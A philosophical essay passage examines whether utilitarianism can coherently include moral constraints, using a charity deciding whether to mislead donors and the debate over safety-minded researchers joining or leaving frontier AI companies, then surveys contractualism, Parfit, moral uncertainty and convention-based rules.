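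This resembles the problem of saying how many lives justify a killing, but it is harder because the competitors' own choices change the number. Suppose there are ten charities, and each one that exaggerates takes 5% of the donations of every charity that is still honest. One starts exaggerating. The other nine will each do the same once their losses reach a limit, and their limits are 5%, 10% and so on up to 45%. The first charity's exaggeration pushes the one with the lowest limit to join in, those two push the next, and soon all ten are exaggerating, though nine of them can say they waited until honesty was costing them too much.

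A higher limit helps only if enough charities share it. If all nine had a limit of 20%, none of them would copy a single dishonest charity. So people who follow the third test need to agree on roughly how much losing justifies the exception, or the exception will gradually destroy norms that most of them wanted to keep.

### Is leaving the race like disarming?

In the autumn, Scott Alexander wrote an essay attacking a position he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". It holds that safety-minded companies must stop and their safety-minded employees must quit, whatever their competitors do. Alexander would prefer a mutual pause, but if that fails, he wants the more careful companies to keep competing. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and criticises the essay in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

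He defended this by returning to disarmament. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that he hates war but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and that he doesn't think any country should give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace prefers a comparison in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second militia is arming to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second militia or arrest its members too.

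The two comparisons rest on different assumptions about what a careful AI company is building. Ukraine's army defends people against a threat from someone else, whereas the second militia is itself a threat. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees the company as more like the militia. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) argues that Alexander's plan works out the same as an openly domineering one, because in both the self-declared good guys accelerate to stay ahead of the bad guys. Alexander could answer that Ukraine's allies also hope to stay ahead. Neither comparison is useful until someone decides whether the company's AI would mainly protect people or endanger them.

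Disarmament may also be a poor comparison because a pause is easier to undo. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its research on more capable AI, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume training if nobody follows its example. A country that has scrapped its army can't rebuild it in time once it has been invaded. The pausing company would find out whether a norm against racing could be made to work before claiming that the norm had failed. Someone who accepts Alexander's third test could reasonably ask for that. Irving concedes that a conditional pause isn't simply an easier version of an unconditional one, because the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors are responding, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

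### Whose beliefs count?

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply on the forum LessWrong to Alexander's spring essay, argues that neither bar can be general. Few people would object to working for a company that used AI to help puppies. People object to the leading companies because they believe those companies might cause human extinction, and to some kinds of activism because they expect dishonesty or violence.

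The reply concludes that people break such a restriction only if they themselves hold the relevant belief. An employee breaks it only if she thinks her company is fairly likely to cause great harm, though she needn't think the job is forbidden. If the company is dangerous but she sincerely believes it is safe, she is mistaken about the facts, and her critics should tell her so instead of accusing her of breaking a rule. The author compares this to a house rule against destroying things, which a guest breaks by smashing a glass on purpose but not by accidentally dropping one.

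This is good advice about accusations but a strange rule about jobs. Suppose a company has 100 researchers. Forty believe it has more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and sixty think the chance is lower. If the rule forbids people from working there when they put the chance above 10%, the forty must leave and the company keeps the sixty who worry least.

A commenter on the reply raised the more general difficulty that a deontological rule has to apply even when people's own beliefs imply that it gives the wrong answer. People can also use a shared rule to coordinate, but only if it binds those with different beliefs and values. A treaty banning a weapon would give two countries little security if either could ignore it after deciding that the weapon was harmless.

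The author answered that a rule can mention beliefs and still be the same rule for everyone. If two people say the same false sentence and only one knows it is false, only that person has broken the rule against lying. Another commenter thought that a prohibition like "thou shalt not kill" gets its strength from being short, and that a version full of conditions would be almost worthless for coordinating a community. The author replied that even this prohibition has unstated conditions, since people who accept it still drive despite the risk of killing someone. They actually forbid murder, meaning intentional and unjustified killing.

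Both commenters have a point, but the example of lying suggests a compromise. A liar has to know that her statement is false, but expecting the lie to do good doesn't excuse her. A bar on AI work could likewise apply to people who think they are helping to build something with a serious chance of killing everyone, even if they also think their own contribution makes the world safer. A bar that excused everyone who expected to do more good than harm would excuse nearly all the people it was meant to restrain.

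### Carlsmith joins, Bengio calls on others to leave

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith holds both of those beliefs. In November 2025, he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after about seven years to join Anthropic and help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in the double digits. He thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic itself would play an important part in that destruction, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also didn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justified the risk. He thought the only viable excuse for trying to build it was that somebody else might do so anyway.

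Carlsmith still thought Anthropic did more good than harm in expectation, even counting its part in speeding up the race, though he was less sure than he would have liked. AI companies can study the most advanced models, share evidence of danger and support regulation, and he expected Anthropic to do more of this than its competitors.

Carlsmith also thought working there might be right even if the company did more harm than good. An employee usually strengthens whatever the employer is doing, but a particular person's work can counteract it. He noted that this leaves open whether the job is "deontologically permissible", but didn't try to settle that in detail. He reported a reasonably strong intuition that at least some people he knew at AI companies were right to be there.

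Philosophers rely on intuitions about the surgeon too, so this isn't a foolish answer. But supporters of a pause have a strong intuition about the camp guard, and Carlsmith's intuition doesn't explain how the two jobs differ.

Carlsmith did address the argument that everyone in the race should stop because they would all be better off if everyone did. Because some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, he denied that Anthropic had to act on the policy it wanted everyone to follow. This is close to the exception in Alexander's third test. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out anyway. One commenter was amazed that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections and the answers to them differently.

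Eleven months later, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, addressed AI researchers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He said that he wasn't judging those who stayed, and that they had real reasons to, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model. He doubted that governments would regulate in time.

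Bengio rejected the argument that the United States must develop the technology before China does, and each American company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally. If every company can excuse itself by pointing to a worse competitor, they can all keep racing and still pass Alexander's third test. Carlsmith's version is a little stricter because it requires competitors who would refuse even a coordinated halt, but each company can easily believe that of the others.

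Both men acknowledged that people in their position can fool themselves. Carlsmith named salary and company shares as possible sources of bias. Bengio admitted that he had spent years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He isn't a neutral adviser either, because he now runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI and wants to recruit the people he is asking to leave.

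### Facts, forecasts and moral limits

Carlsmith and Bengio agree on many of the facts. Neither thinks any company is ready to build superintelligence safely, and both want someone to restrain all the companies. People inside the same company can agree on this and still choose differently. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, some key employees endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe but kept their jobs.

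They disagree more about what safety work inside a company achieves. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, describes one side as arguing that a company can't release a model until it behaves acceptably, so safety researchers mostly help the company release models sooner. The other side thinks these researchers are learning things that may make much more powerful systems safe. Public evidence of how often safety findings have delayed a release could narrow this disagreement.

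Other disagreements are about forecasts. Halberstadt thinks that if a worried person turns down a safety job, someone equally talented and less worried will take it. The camp guard could say the same about his replacement, so this prediction can't show that a job is permissible, but it matters to anyone who chooses by results. Halberstadt also advises new employees to announce what would make them resign, which would at least let others check whether they kept their word.

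Alexander's plan depends on the careful companies having a long enough lead to stop and make their AI safe before others catch up. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) disputes the idea that the public is a "wild and crazy god" that is dangerous to awaken. If Grace is right, the first camp has much less reason to fear the second camp's mass campaigning.

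A difference of two percentage points in a forecast can reverse the answer on whether safety-minded people should join an AI company, and nobody can estimate the effects of joining that precisely. In Alexander's example, one company has a 90% chance of ending the world if it wins the race and the other has an 80% chance. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 85%. If safety-minded staff raise the better company's chance of winning to 60%, the risk falls to 84% (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 90). With 8 billion people alive, that one-point drop saves 80 million lives in expectation. But if their work also speeds up the race enough to add two points to each company's risk, the total rises to 86%, and they should have stayed away.

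Discussion can bring forecasts closer together. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) report that they exchanged and revised statements until they had convinced each other on many points. But they were debating where money and effort would do the most good, and two people can agree about that and still disagree about which jobs are wrong to take.

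Even if everyone accepted the more hopeful figures, on which taking the job reduces the risk from 85% to 84%, a moral disagreement would remain. A utilitarian would take the job. Someone who believes in a moral rule against helping to build world-ending technology would refuse, and better forecasts wouldn't change her mind. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only for people who accept some combination of four claims: that making AI safe is close to hopeless, at least in a race; that racing is deontologically evil; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help to bring about a pause. Only the second claim is about a moral limit, and Mowshowitz is inclined to accept it even though he isn't a deontologist.

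People who accept that limit may still draw it in different places. A doctor who treats prisoners in a brutal camp seems very different from a guard who beats them slightly less, even if both reduce the prisoners' suffering by the same amount. Perhaps the limit forbids doing the dangerous work but allows working to make it less dangerous. That would permit Carlsmith's job and forbid one that makes the models more powerful. SURA makes no such distinction and tells both employees to quit. If Bengio is right that companies want safety work that helps them ship the next model, the safety researcher's job may be less like the doctor's than it seems.

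Bengio also wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, this might rule out his own project, since LawZero is building AI too and can't reduce the risk to exactly zero. He presumably means that nobody should run risks close to the present ones. Carlsmith agrees that no company should be allowed to impose such risks, but he went to work for one that he believes is imposing them. This is consistent if the limit applies to what a company does and not to everyone who works there. A supporter of a pause who thinks the limit also applies to employees would conclude that Carlsmith shouldn't work there.

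## Could any principle settle the disagreement?

Supporters of a pause and people who join AI companies would disagree less if they shared a principle for choosing constraints, one that explained why killing and lying are forbidden and whether some jobs are too. But any such principle faces a dilemma. If it justifies constraints only by their good results, there seems to be no reason to obey one whenever breaking it would do more good. Lyons argued in this way that following rules collapses into judging each act separately. If the principle justifies constraints by something else, such as respect for persons, then something besides well-being matters, and the view is no longer purely utilitarian.

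Utilitarianism contains no grounds for restricting its own scope, as the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), so a utilitarian can't justify applying it only to choices between innocent options. If only well-being matters, it matters in surgeons' decisions as much as in budget officials'. Hare and Hooker can keep constraints in nearly every real case, but only because people judge badly, or would if they accepted looser rules.

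The other side of the dilemma looks less serious. Someone who says "but no funny business" has already admitted that she isn't a pure utilitarian, and her view needn't be inconsistent. Goodin remarks that all maximising happens under constraints, and that it remains interesting unless they are very tight. For example, a charity director with £1 million to spend still maximises the number of lives she can save with it.

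But unlike a budget, a ban on misleading donors rules out things she is able to do, and people can fairly ask where the ban comes from. She also loses a useful argument, because she can no longer reply that only well-being counts when someone says that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. So appealing to something besides results changes her theory, not just its name, though it doesn't make the theory contradictory. It will settle disagreements only if everyone who honestly applies her other reason arrives at the same constraints.

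### What nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, we test a principle by comparing the strongest objection any one person has to it with the strongest objection any one person has to each alternative. If every alternative would burden somebody else more, a reasonable person withdraws her objection. Different people's objections can't be added together, so an innocent person's electric shocks outweigh any number of viewers' disappointment at missing a televised match.

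People can also object to how a principle treats them, even if it doesn't reduce their well-being. Suppose a lawn survives as long as 90% of people keep off it. A rule that let only a privileged racial minority walk on it would give some people pleasure and leave the grass unharmed. Others could still reject that rule, even if the alternative were to let nobody walk on the lawn.

A completion has to say whether an act's permissibility depends directly on the agent's intentions, and Scanlon holds that it doesn't. He imagines a dying patient who wants a drug that will end her pain but also kill her. A doctor who gives it in order to inherit her money shows bad character, but Scanlon thinks giving the drug is still permissible. By the same reasoning, if two fundraisers send out the same easily misread sentence, it can't be wrong for one and permissible for the other just because only one hopes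 donors will misread it.

The surgeon case is harder. Scanlon says that prospective patients could reasonably reject a principle that let doctors sacrifice them for their organs. But each of the five patients will die if the surgeon is forbidden to operate, so each has as much to lose as the young man. Comparing people one at a time produces a tie. Scanlon breaks such ties in favour of the larger number when we can rescue only one of two groups. Without some rule like that, the director would have no reason to prefer saving ten people to saving three. But the same rule would favour the five patients in the surgeon case.

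Scanlon needs a further idea to protect the young man. He suggests people might accept that "the positive value of saving others does not justify killing someone". Many people accept this, but it is close to the constraint they hoped the test would explain.

Critics make a similar complaint about the whole theory. If we may reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, we must already know which acts are wrong. Contractualists reply that "it is wrong" isn't an admissible objection, because wrongness, unlike pain or disrespect, isn't something that happens to a person. Suikkanen reports in *Contractualism* that critics still say the theory is redundant and can't justify the kinds of distinctions deontologists rely on.

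The test doesn't clearly forbid misleading donors either. A donor can object that the charity manipulated her, but someone who will die without the extra money has a much stronger complaint. One contractualist might therefore permit the misleading campaign, while another might reject it, using the rule consequentialist's reply about what would happen if every charity did the same. Both would be applying the test sincerely, and their disagreement would be partly about that prediction.

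### Parfit's mountain

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of rule consequentialism, Kant's ethics and contractualism all support the same principles. If he was right, nobody has to choose between good results and respect for persons. According to his "Triple Theory", an act is wrong just when it breaks a principle that meets three conditions: it would make things go best, it is the only one everyone could rationally will to be a universal law, and no one could reasonably reject it. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, describe the three theories as climbers going up one mountain by different routes.

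The moral theories Parfit tries to reconcile converge partly because he changed one of them, Scanlon's contractualism. Scanlon lets people object to a principle only on behalf of single individuals, while Parfit also lets them object that it makes the world worse overall. Suppose we can either spare one person a great burden or give small benefits to many people who are already better off, and the rules with the best results favour the many. Scanlon's test allows the one person to reject those rules, but Parfit's also allows the others to reply that the rule this person prefers would do less good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people who valued contractualism for protecting individuals are likely to think that Parfit has abandoned it.

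Even if the argument succeeds, it supports following the rules with the best results, and well-informed rule consequentialists can disagree about which rules those are. Act-by-act utilitarianism is also not one of the theories the argument tries to unite, so someone who holds it would first have to give it up. Parfit (2017) maintained that some normative questions have no answer, and the exact number of lives that would justify a killing could well be one of them.

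### Adjusting rules to cases and cases to rules

Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that we can't derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have to justify them by some appeal to human judgment. The political philosopher John Rawls described a method for doing this, called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people using this method adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree. The entry calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

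Suppose the director is sure that misleading donors is wrong, and tries the principle "never deceive anyone". That would forbid surprise parties, so she narrows it to "never deceive people about facts they rely on when making an important decision". But this forbids Hare's lie to the East German border guards, who relied on what travellers told them. She can either narrow the principle again, perhaps to decisions the other person has a right to make, or conclude that Hare should not have lied. Rawls also wanted people to consider rival principles and the arguments for them, so she has to consider the utilitarian case for misleading her donors.

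This is better than adding a new rule after every unwelcome conclusion, as Hoel complained that effective altruists do. Each revision has to make sense of other cases too, and it may overturn the judgment that prompted it.

The method may not lead two people to agree, though. A second director who starts out thinking that exaggeration in a good cause is harmless could be just as careful and end up with a different rule. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modeled a community using the method. Even after guaranteeing that each individual would reach an equilibrium and putting numerous constraints on how individuals deliberated, they found it surprisingly difficult for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Real people have other ways of persuading each other, but the result is a reason not to assume that enough reflection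 will produce agreement.

### Weighing theories by how likely they are

People who can't decide which theory is true still have to act. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare several ways of doing so, using the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. Her credences, meaning how likely she thinks each theory is to be true, are as follows:

- 40% in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare
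- 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams
- 10% in one that counts all animals
- 20% in a ban on eating pork

If Kira follows her favourite theory, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams, which is permissible under two theories in which she has a combined credence of 50%. If she instead weights how good each option is under each theory by her credence in that theory, she probably orders lentil curry, because the stakes are much higher under the theories on which the other dishes are wrong.

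The third method runs into trouble when theories measure different things. Suppose the director gives utilitarianism a 10% chance of being right and a theory with a constraint against killing 90%. On the utilitarian view, killing one person is better than the honest campaign by 990 lives, which counts as 99 after she multiplies by 0.1. On the other view, killing is worse, and the verdict depends on how much worse. If it is as bad as losing 100 lives, she subtracts 90 and should kill. If it is as bad as losing 200, she subtracts 180 and should not. The verdict changes at 110, and philosophers have no widely accepted way of comparing the two theories' units, so she still has to choose a number, even though she wanted a method that would spare her from choosing a threshold.

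When the stakes are high, a theory that she barely believes can also determine her choice. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) discusses this problem. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human.

Bostrom (2009) sketched an alternative in which moral theories send delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to their credence. A theory can't gain delegates by claiming that the stakes are huge. Suppose the director divides her credence among three theories, each of which tells her to save as many lives as it allows:

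| Theory | Delegates | First choice | Prefers to killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 40 | Killing (1,000 lives) | Nothing |
| No killing or theft | 35 | Misleading donors (14) | Misleading, honesty |
| No killing, theft or misleading | 25 | Honest campaign (10) | Honesty, misleading |

The same beliefs produce different verdicts under two ordinary voting systems. If the plan with the most first choices wins, the director kills someone. If the parliament eliminates the least popular plan and transfers its votes, the 25 supporters of honesty switch to misleading donors, and that plan beats killing by 60 votes to 40.

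Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer a third system, in which the delegates bargain as if a lottery will choose the plan, with each plan's chance equal to its share of the vote. The 60 delegates who oppose killing face a 40% chance of it, so they have a strong reason to offer a compromise. But the utilitarians expect the lottery to save about 407 lives (0.40 × 1,000 + 0.35 × 14 + 0.25 × 10). To give that up, they might demand that the director donate most of her income for life. After the bargaining, the plan with the most votes wins, although the delegates don't know this in advance. If the two groups opposed to killing fail to unite behind one plan, killing still wins by 40 votes to 35.

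Newberry and Ord call the parliament a family of possible solutions, and concede that a full specification may be about as hard to find as an ideal system of government. Bostrom described his sketch as "a bit under-determined". The parliament can also have circular preferences. If three equal parties rank three plans in certain orders, it will prefer the first plan to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

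Specialists don't agree on a method either. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* examined a related proposal and tentatively preferred multiplying by credence, but acknowledged that no existing theory "commands widespread assent". It also isn't safe to let credences vary freely with the situation, for instance by trusting deontology more in hospitals. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that, with some methods, this can make a person rank one option above an alternative that is better according to every theory she considers.

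Dividing resources between moral theories is a possible compromise when a donor is splitting her money, but not when a surgeon must decide whether to kill a patient. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that some philanthropists distribute billions of dollars this way, roughly matching each charity's share to their credence in the theories that recommend it.

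All these methods take a person's credences as given. If one director thinks constraints are probably real and another thinks they are probably an illusion, both can use the same parliament correctly and still disagree about whether to kill.

### A different ethics for each job

Some disagreements about constraints may arise because people have different jobs in mind. Goodin (1995), in *Government house utilitarianism*, proposes classifying utilitarian theories by who should do the calculating. He thinks utilitarianism is a poor guide to private life but a good one for public officials. We want a minister to calculate the effects of a policy, but we don't want a friend to do that for every kind gesture. The same minister should feed his own children at home but shouldn't put them first when he distributes disaster relief.

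Goodin reclaims for his title a phrase that Williams used as an insult. He says secrecy isn't what attracts him to the view, though as a utilitarian he can't rule it out before calculating its effects.

He also thinks utilitarian officials would respect most rights. They know averages better than individual circumstances, and have to govern through general rules that the public soon learns. Suppose a state punishes half of all thieves and nobody else, so that stealing raises a person's risk of punishment by 50 percentage points. If it also punishes one innocent person in ten, the difference falls to 40 points and theft becomes more tempting. A policy of punishing innocent people whenever it seems useful would therefore undermine itself.

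This is a good argument about policies, but it doesn't cover a single secret exception. Goodin accepts that an official might face a riot that only hanging an innocent man could stop. He denies only that officials could do such things systematically and keep getting the same benefits. He also believes that officials must sometimes "dirty their hands" by doing what would be wrong for a private person. Anyone who says "no funny business" because she fears powerful people with grand plans will think officials should have less latitude than private people.

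In *Care ethics for people, consequentialism for governments, deontology for judges* (2026), the economist John Quiggin builds on Goodin's view. For private life, he recommends an ethics of care, which starts from relationships between particular people. He complains that in many of the stories used against utilitarianism, we are in direct contact with someone and are asked to sacrifice that person for a benefit we have to take on faith. He thinks governments should choose policies by their results for everyone, while judges should apply the law even when another ruling would do more good in the case before them.

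This settles some cases well. A grandmother may pay for her grandson's car repairs, but a health minister may not reserve vaccines for her own relatives. The charity director, however, is a private citizen spending other people's money on strangers, so she doesn't clearly belong in any of Quiggin's three groups. The surgeon has a personal duty to the young man and also works in an institution that allocates scarce organs.

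Quiggin admits that the boundaries aren't neat and that he hasn't worked out the argument in detail. Even with clear boundaries, someone would have to choose the rules that judges enforce. If governments choose them for their results, the same dilemma applies to that choice.

### Doing without a master principle

W. D. Ross would have denied that the director needs a single principle. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return favours, distribute benefits justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. He called these "prima facie" duties, because each counts in favour of an act but another may outweigh it. Someone who breaks a promise to help accident victims does the right thing, but she still has a duty to make it up to the person she let down.

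On this view, doing good is one duty among several, so the director doesn't have to attach constraints to a theory that has no place for them. She knows that deceiving donors counts against the misleading campaign and that saving four more people counts in its favour. Ross thought she must then use her judgment. A contractualist wants the duties to be more unified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a contractualist can say that torture is worse than an equally painful lightning strike because the torturer treats the victim in a way nobody could justify to her. Ross's follower can answer that the pain also matters directly. Neither answer gives the director a way to weigh a lie against four lives.

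The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy went further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), arguing that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it, but that reason may disappear if I discover that you stole it from a library. Bluffing at poker deceives people, but the deception doesn't seem to count against it at all. If Dancy is right, even a very long list of forbidden acts could be wrong about the next case.

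But people who promise "no funny business" usually want others to rely on them. A donor learns very little from a director's promise to judge each deception on its merits, because the donor can't predict what the director will do or show afterwards that the director broke the promise. Dancy's view may describe moral reasons accurately and still be a poor basis for a promise.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took a middle position, which he illustrated with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers ordinary cars and can keep them out, even though people can argue about whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. Hart thought that general rules have such unclear cases because lawmakers can't foresee every situation and haven't decided what they would want in the ones they overlook.

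A ban on deceiving donors could work the same way. It would clearly forbid inventing a patient, but it's less clear whether it would forbid choosing the most cheerful photograph from a grim clinic. Hart's example supports completing the phrase with an imperfect rule, and even the bare phrase has some clear cases, such as the surgeon. But judges have the authority to decide whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle, and nobody has the authority to decide whether "no funny business" allows a safety researcher to join an AI company.

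### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on why

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) explains that people who disagree about basic principles can still share a legal system, often by making "incompletely theorized agreements". For example, some people want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, and others because an obscure plant may yield a medicine. They can support the same law without deciding whose reason is better. People may also agree on a 60 mph speed limit, and that it applies to a particular driver, without sharing a theory of punishment.

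People who accept "utilitarianism, but no funny business" usually agree on an abstract principle while disagreeing about cases. Sunstein notes the same pattern among people who all condemn murder but disagree about abortion. Such agreements can give a group stability and room to adapt, according to the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), but they can also conceal how much its members disagree.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein observes that when people in well-functioning legal systems disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more specific. The two camps in the AI dispute could try this. Even if they never agree on what makes an act deontologically wrong, they could agree, each for their own reasons, that an employee must not hide evidence of danger and that a campaigner must not forge it. They could then look for similar cases.

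The approach works less well when the disputed case is the one that matters most. People who agree about forged evidence may still disagree about taking the job, and comparing cases won't help if one person compares the researcher to a camp guard and the other to a prison doctor. Friends arguing about ethics can also go on indefinitely, whereas judges have to reach a verdict by some deadline and the losing side usually has to accept it.

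People can also agree on a case and be wrong. Sunstein defends these agreements partly because they help diverse people live together with mutual respect, but a community could live that way while agreeing to something unjust.

### Choosing rules by convention

For some questions, having an answer matters more than having the best one. Drivers can keep to the left or the right, as long as everyone nearby does the same. People could similarly settle what "no funny business" means by convention. The first of Sunstein's 1994 lectures has an epigraph in which Justice Stephen Breyer explains why the US Sentencing Commission relied on past practice instead of working out a fully rational scheme. Breyer said that good arguments pointed in opposite directions, and that anyone who doubted this could rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and see whether their friends produced the same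 list.

*Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* gives a utilitarian version of this idea. It treats institutions as equilibria, patterns of behaviour that people have reason to keep to while others do. Institutions give individuals specific responsibilities that they couldn't get from the principle of utility alone. For example, a lifeguard rota makes a particular person responsible for watching a particular stretch of beach. Utilitarians can then compare institutions to see which are better.

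A charity could publish a list of forbidden acts: inventing patients, citing statistics without a source, spending a restricted donation on something else. Donors could check each item without sharing the director's theory of ethics. But a published list can miss new kinds of misconduct and encourage people to look for loopholes. FTX's critics could write a rule that covered exactly what the company did only after it had collapsed. Adding "or anything similar" would cover more cases, but someone would have to decide what counts as similar.

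Law supplies that person, along with penalties and a procedure for changing the rules. Goodin explains that utilitarians should want laws to be general because people can plan their lives around them and learn to follow simple rules without constant supervision. But many lies are legal, and so is much of the AI research that supporters of a pause consider monstrous. Law can also forbid a good act, as Hare's traveller knew when he hid Fräulein Schmidt in his luggage. Someone whose only restriction is the law has a fairly definite view, but what it forbids varies by country.

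People can also bind themselves in advance. A researcher who follows Halberstadt's advice to announce what would make her resign could name specific test results and ask a colleague outside the company to judge whether they have occurred. This protects her from revising her standards once she has a salary to lose. But another researcher may choose much weaker conditions and keep her word just as faithfully. Either may find, years later, that resigning as promised would do serious harm. She would then have to do that harm or break a public promise, and breaking the promise would be a fairly clear case of funny business.

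Her reasons for keeping the promise raise the original dilemma again. If only results matter, she should break it whenever that would do more good, even after counting the damage to trust. If the promise binds her in its own right, something besides results matters. The charity director faces the same question about her published list, but her donors can check whether her patients exist before she answers it.
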